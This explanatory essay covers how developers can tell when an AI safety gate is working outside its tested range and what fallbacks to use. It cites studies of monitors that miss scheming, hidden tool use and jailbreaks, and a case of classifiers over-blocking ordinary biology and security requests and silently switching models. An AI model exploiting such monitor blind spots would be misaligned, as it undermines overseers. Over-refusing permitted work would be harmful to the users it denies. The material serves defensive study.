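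A range check misses any condition that nobody listed, and it can give the wrong result if a measurement is wrong, such as the wind speed that a responder types into ALOHA. Unfamiliar behaviour can also appear in text that looks ordinary. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected seven kinds of misbehaviour by AI assistants and found that simple measures such as length and complexity did not pick them out.

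### The gate's own confidence

Most classifiers produce a probability along with a verdict, so a developer can have the gate decline to decide when the probability is low, a method called selective classification. C. K. Chow gave the standard rule for it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for declining, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is below 1 − d. For example, if the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when that probability is at least 90%.

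A safety gate's threshold should depend on how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to hold a harmless action for review. If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad, the gate should hold any action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, even though nearly all of those actions are harmless.

Holding more actions instead of deciding them lowers a gate's error rate but also its coverage, the share of actions it decides. Suppose a gate makes 30 errors in 1,000 actions, 15 of them among the 50 actions it is least sure about. Holding those 50 cuts the error rate from 3% to 1.6% and lowers coverage to 95%. If the 150 next least certain actions contain seven errors, holding them too cuts the error rate only to 1% and lowers coverage to 80%.

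This works only if errors are concentrated among the doubtful cases, and outside the valid regime they often aren't. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models on images with added disturbances such as cloud and blur. As the disturbance grew, the benefit of setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became negative. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also found that classifiers became confidently wrong when their inputs shifted in such ways, and recommends a separate check for these shifts.

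A classifier's confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs because it learns only what separates its own categories. A simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts s to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 6 gives 99.8%. An unfamiliar input with an extreme value of one feature can get a very high score even if the rest of it looks nothing like the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an aeroplane.

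They found the same problem in text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96% accurate on familiar data. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 92% of the pairs in each of two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, involves the same task as the training data, so BART's confidence there may have been justified. The other, QNLI, involves the different task of judging whether a sentence answers a question.

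Safety classifiers can be overconfident too. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate models tested, but it was wrong with over 90% confidence substantially more often than the paper's own model. Resetting the threshold may not help for long. *VX-One* (2026), a study of cyberattack classifiers, found no threshold that carried over from one setting to another, and concluded that a confidently wrong model needs recalibrating on data from the new setting.

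Low confidence, by contrast, can raise a false alarm, because it often marks a hard case of a familiar kind. Li and colleagues found that image classifiers were unusually unsure about photographs with several objects, although the training set contained many such photographs. Holding these cases may still be worthwhile, since the gate is more likely to get them wrong.

### Distance from the training data

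Another kind of check ignores the verdict and measures how far a case lies from the training examples. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, where

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the new case's features, μ is the average of each feature over the training examples, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two features, the formula becomes

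D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the features' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them.

Suppose a coding agent runs an average of 50 commands per familiar session, with a standard deviation of 10, and edits an average of 20 files, with a standard deviation of 5. It usually edits more files in longer sessions, and the correlation between the two counts is 0.9. A session with 70 commands and 30 edited files is two standard deviations above average on both counts, and its Mahalanobis distance is 2.1. A session with 70 commands and only 10 edited files is also two standard deviations from average on each count, but its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9 because that combination is unusual. If the counts follow a bell curve, only 1% of familiar sessions have a distance above 3.0.

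A range check would pass both sessions because each number is within its usual range. The distance flags the unusual combination, like the heavy molecule that dissolves easily in water. The flagged session is not necessarily dangerous, since the agent may just be running many tests.

With language models, developers usually calculate the distance from thousands of activations instead of two counts. The check can then respond to features that nobody listed, but only if the model represents them. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, because the training task had not required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes a similar argument about classifiers trained only on X-rays. Knowing that an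 image is an X-ray does not help to diagnose a disease, so the classifier discards that information and cannot detect other kinds of image.

A distance measure can therefore do very well on one kind of unfamiliar input and badly on another. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), one measure missed 1% of images from entirely different fields but 81% of unfamiliar categories from the same field. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) found that methods that detect complicated unfamiliar images can miss simple ones that are obviously different, such as plain textures or the noise from a failing sensor.

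### Results on language models

Feng and colleagues ran the most direct test of these checks on AI misbehaviour. Existing safety classifiers have already been trained on most known kinds of misbehaviour, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that left out the seven kinds they wanted to test. They added a Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text poorly. They combined these two measures with the classifier's score, so a conversation could trigger the alarm by looking unsafe, unfamiliar or some of both. In every case they set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

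| Share of unsafe conversations caught | Classifier alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46% | 65% | 70% |
| False claims about using tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37% | 48% | 51% |
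| Extreme flattery | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| Attempts to control the user | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31% | 38% | 39% |

The averages that Feng and colleagues report, 38.8% for the classifier alone and 45.7% with both checks, are higher because they include the familiar kinds. The improvement is useful, but even the best combination missed about 60% of the unfamiliar misbehaviour. It did worst on the kinds that matter most to a gate on a coding agent, such as hidden tool use, where the assistant might secretly send a user's data to someone else. Perplexity helped little there because the researchers averaged it over the whole conversation, which, as in a probe that averages its token scores, diluted the effect of a few strange tokens.

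The distance also flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. As a regime check, this was correct because the classifier had no safety training in Swahili, though Feng and colleagues count these flags as false alarms. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance's reference data, which they present as an easy remedy, it flagged only 7.6%. Those examples made Swahili look familiar without showing that the classifier could recognise a harmful request in Swahili, and the English-trained probes tested by Balani and Panda did much worse in that language. A developer should test the gate on harmful cases from a new setting before adjusting the regime check to accept that setting.

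Checks detect unfamiliar text better when it differs more clearly from the training data. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.96 for detecting four kinds of text unlike a summarising model's training data.

### Disagreement between models

A developer can also run several classifiers and treat disagreement as a warning, but models that share an error will give the same wrong answer. Feng and colleagues combined five safety classifiers by taking the highest score. The group caught 29% of the unfamiliar misbehaviour, slightly less than a single classifier, because the scores were highly correlated. More training data can make this worse. Li and colleagues point out that models trained on more familiar data give the same answer with more confidence, even for inputs unlike that data.

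Disagreement between classifiers should be more useful when they receive different information. For example, one could read a command while another examines its effects in an isolated copy of the project, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Running commands in the copy takes time, so a developer might do it only for those that run scripts or delete files.

### Tracking errors over time

Some checks look for a rise in the gate's error rate instead of judging each case. Rerunning an ordinary statistical test after every new case produces too many false alarms, because each run is another chance for one. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports simulations in which a test designed to have a 10% false alarm rate soon exceeded that rate when it was checked continuously.

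Their alternative is a sequential test, which works in three steps:

1. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate from the tests before deployment.
2. After each new labelled case, recalculate a lower bound on the error rate in use. This bound is designed to stay valid however often someone looks at it.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

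If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit that the developer sets in advance. This guarantee makes detection slower. In one simulation, the uncertainty from 1,000 test cases was about 2.5 percentage points, and the tolerance was 5 points. With those figures, a gate that made 10% errors in testing would raise the alarm only when the lower bound on its error rate in use passed 17.5%. Smaller rises in errors take longer to detect, according to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023).

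The method raises no alarm for changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network that reads handwritten digits on distorted images. The only distortion that consistently made the network perform worse was moving the digit within the picture, which hardly affects a person's ability to read it. Blurred digits and digits with a zigzag drawn across them look stranger, so a check based on appearance could have raised an alarm for the wrong images.

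A gate can still fail often under a rare condition without much change in its average error rate. Suppose 2% of actions are out of regime and the gate gets half of them wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall error rate rises only from 1% to about 2%, so a test with a tolerance of 5 percentage points would probably never raise an alarm. A developer who suspects that the gate fails under a particular condition needs a separate sequential test for that condition.

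Sequential tests also need correct labels for at least some cases, though these can arrive late. The labelled cases must include actions that the gate allowed, because reviewing only blocked actions cannot reveal a missed hazard. Random audits can supply these labels. If one allowed action in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers need a random sample of about 3,000 allowed actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one. They could inspect a larger share of the actions with high Mahalanobis distances, as long as they correct for this when estimating the overall rate of harmful actions.

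Audits can reveal failures in conditions that nobody listed, so they are the best complement to range checks. However, they find harm only after it has happened, and reviewers must be able to see each action's effects as well as the command.

### Why no check works everywhere

The general problem is to recognise unfamiliar cases with a method built only from familiar examples. Machine learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can do this in general. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. The same command may come from a kind of project the developer tested or from one nobody has tested, and a method that sees only the command can't classify it correctly in both cases.

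The problem remains even when the two groups never overlap. Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples of ordinary sessions. The gaps between them might contain more ordinary sessions, or they might contain a new kind of attack. A method that learns only from these examples draws the same boundary in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

These theorems rule out a guarantee for all possible data, but a method may still work under narrower conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection is possible if some minimum distance separates unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. If the familiar cases also lie within a region of limited size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. A change of language might create such a gap, but an attacker would try to avoid one by making a harmful request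 look as ordinary as possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the original work, advises designing different methods for different situations.

Li and colleagues raise a different objection, that common methods measure the wrong thing. Low confidence means that the classifier does not strongly favour any of its known categories, and a large distance means that the input produces unusual internal features. Neither shows that the input comes from a new source. Larger models reduce the resulting errors only slowly. Even with the largest image model they tested, a detector trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images had an AUROC below 0.95 (1 is perfect) on a difficult test, because the model's features did not fully distinguish the two groups.

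They also tried training a classifier with examples of unfamiliar objects. One classifier learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar examples. It later recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Similarly, a gate trained on last year's attacks could recognise variations of them but miss a new kind of attack.

Some of the poor results in this field come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that had included a category from the training data among its "unfamiliar" examples. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91. The paper still reports, as Li and colleagues do, a gap between such methods and a detector that has seen the unfamiliar data.

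The developer of a safety gate needs to know where the gate's verdicts are likely to be wrong, which is not quite the question that Li and colleagues want answered. A gate can be accurate on data from a new source, as BART may have been on SNLI, and it can be wrong about a familiar-looking command. Distance and confidence are indirect evidence of where the gate is wrong, so the developer has to compare them with actual errors before relying on them.

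### How many alarms are false

Even an accurate regime check raises mostly false alarms if few cases are out of regime. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 2% are out of regime, and the check catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of regime | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| In regime | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
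| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged actions are out of regime, and the gate fails to flag 2,000 out-of-regime actions. If only 0.2% of all actions were out of regime, the share of correct flags would fall to 3.5%. In the original example, cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise that share from 27% to 65%, but a stricter threshold would usually miss more out-of-regime actions.

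Most of the correctly flagged actions are probably harmless too. If one out-of-regime action in 100 is dangerous, the 67,000 flagged actions include 180 dangerous ones, or about one in 370. Reviewing all 67,000 at one minute each would take more than 1,100 hours. So the right fallback depends on both how many actions a check flags and how dangerous they might be.

### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Suits | Main weakness |
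|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Actions that can wait and could do lasting harm | Stops legitimate work, some of it urgent |
| Hold it for a person | A small number of cases that someone has time to examine | Slow, and reviewers get tired |
| Pass it to a stronger classifier | Large numbers of doubtful cases | The stronger classifier may have the same blind spot |
| Reduce the agent's permissions | Work that can continue in a reversible way | Someone must work out the safe permissions in advance |

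Suppose a user asks a coding agent in Swahili to free disk space, and the developer has tested the gate only in English and Spanish. Blocking the deletion protects the files, but the disk may fill up. Holding the deletion lets the user check the list of files first. A stronger classifier could decide without waiting for the user, if its developer has tested it in Swahili. With reduced permissions, the agent could compress the files or move them to cheaper storage, and the user could reverse any mistake.

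Unlike the other options, reducing permissions limits the harm without requiring anyone to judge the case correctly, so it should be the first choice wherever a reversible version of the action exists. Sending an email or publishing a password has no reversible version, so those actions need a block or a hold.

Passing cases to a stronger classifier is already common. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads Claude Opus 5's internal activations on every request and passes anything it flags to a second stage. A request that the probe scores as clearly safe never reaches the second stage, as with the pair of classifiers tested on Gemini.

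### Claude Fable 5's weaker substitute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a fallback similar to reduced permissions. When classifiers flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so Fable 5's coverage was above 95%. Anthropic did not say how many of the flagged requests were harmful, so an error rate cannot be calculated from that figure.

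The classifiers judged the subject of a request and did not separately check whether they were within their valid regime. But Anthropic set the threshold so that only requests rated clearly safe got through, which it calls a safety margin. Doubtful cases went to the fallback, as with Chow's rule when misses are serious. Such a margin cannot stop an unfamiliar harmful request that the classifier rates as clearly safe.

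At launch, the classifiers had a very wide margin for biology and blocked almost every question, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic confirmed that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement gave no miss rate for either version. Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a looser threshold.

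The fallback protects people only if the substitute lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers sent those tasks to the older model. The fallback therefore removed Fable 5's extra ability but not the ability Opus 4.8 already had. By August the substitute for biology was the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic described as less capable than Fable 5 in that field. Each new substitute needs its own assessment.

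The response to a flag also depended on the product. In Anthropic's apps, the system switched models and told the user. Users could turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag paused the conversation until they edited the request or sent it to a weaker model. For developers who connected their own software to Fable 5, Anthropic blocked the request by default and returned a reason, leaving them to arrange a fallback.

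Another classifier, aimed at requests to help develop advanced AI models, initially switched models without telling the user. Anthropic made the switch visible after researchers protested (Fortune, 2026). A hidden fallback can lead people to trust a weaker answer as if it came from the stronger model. It also makes evidence about both models less reliable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

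### When blocking is unsafe

Blocking an action can lead to harm that the action would have prevented. Anthropic says Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers could mistakenly block harmless tasks such as incident response, log analysis and installing security patches. A company under attack may need help with these tasks within minutes. In this case, switching to a weaker model is safer than refusing, because the company still gets some help.

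Blocking an agent in the middle of a task can also do damage. If it has copied half of a database to a new server and redirected users there, stopping it may leave them without the half it has not copied. Like a propellant crew at Vandenberg or a self-driving vehicle at the edge of its domain, an agent needs a safe way to stop, which means a plan for finishing or undoing what it has started. The best time for a regime check is before the agent's first irreversible step.

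To choose sensibly, a developer has to estimate the harm that doing nothing could cause. Suppose an agent wants to disconnect a server because it has found signs of a break-in, and there is a 20% chance it is mistaken. A needless disconnection would interrupt service for an hour, while leaving a real intruder connected could expose every customer's records. Unless the gate has some other way to contain the intruder, it should allow the disconnection and alert a person, even if the case is out of regime.

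### How frequent holds wear out reviewers

Holding every flagged action for a person would recreate the problem that Claude Code's automatic gate was meant to solve. Reviewers who did no better than the human testers in Anthropic's study would stop only about 25 of the 180 dangerous actions in the base-rate example, and about nine once they were tired.

A stronger classifier could reduce the number of holds. If it cleared 95% of the harmless flagged actions and kept 90% of the dangerous ones, reviewers would see about 3,500 actions instead of 67,000, and one in 22 would be dangerous instead of one in 370. The classifier would also let 18 dangerous actions through. The smaller workload would justify this if reviewers would otherwise approve most of those 18, but not if the classifier failed on exactly the unfamiliar cases that the regime check was meant to catch.

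Developers can also limit holds to the number of cases reviewers can examine properly, and use blocks or reduced permissions for the rest. Including known dangerous test cases among the held cases would show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Each hold should include the check that failed, such as "This request is in an untested language", because a bare request for approval doesn't give the reviewer anything to investigate.

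### Replacing the gate with a larger model

A developer can reduce a simple gate's blind spots by replacing it with a larger model. In tests by Feng and colleagues, safety classifiers of every type caught more unfamiliar misbehaviour as the underlying models grew. A larger model may handle more languages and recognise harmful requests in more forms, which widens its valid regime. It is often the better gate when the extra cost and delay are acceptable.

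But a larger model still has a valid regime, and increasing size alone may be an inefficient way to extend it. Feng and colleagues found that a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), combined with their best regime checks, matched or beat one about 20 times larger without them. Training on more kinds of misbehaviour greatly improved detection of hidden tool use and scheming when the researchers left those out of the training data, but made little difference for most of the other kinds.

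Some failures can occur with a model of any size, because no model can determine from a command alone what an unseen script will delete or whose job the agent is about to cancel.

A larger gate is also harder to test because its failures are rarer. Fifty-nine cases without a miss are enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, but a claim that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 such cases for each condition the claim covers.
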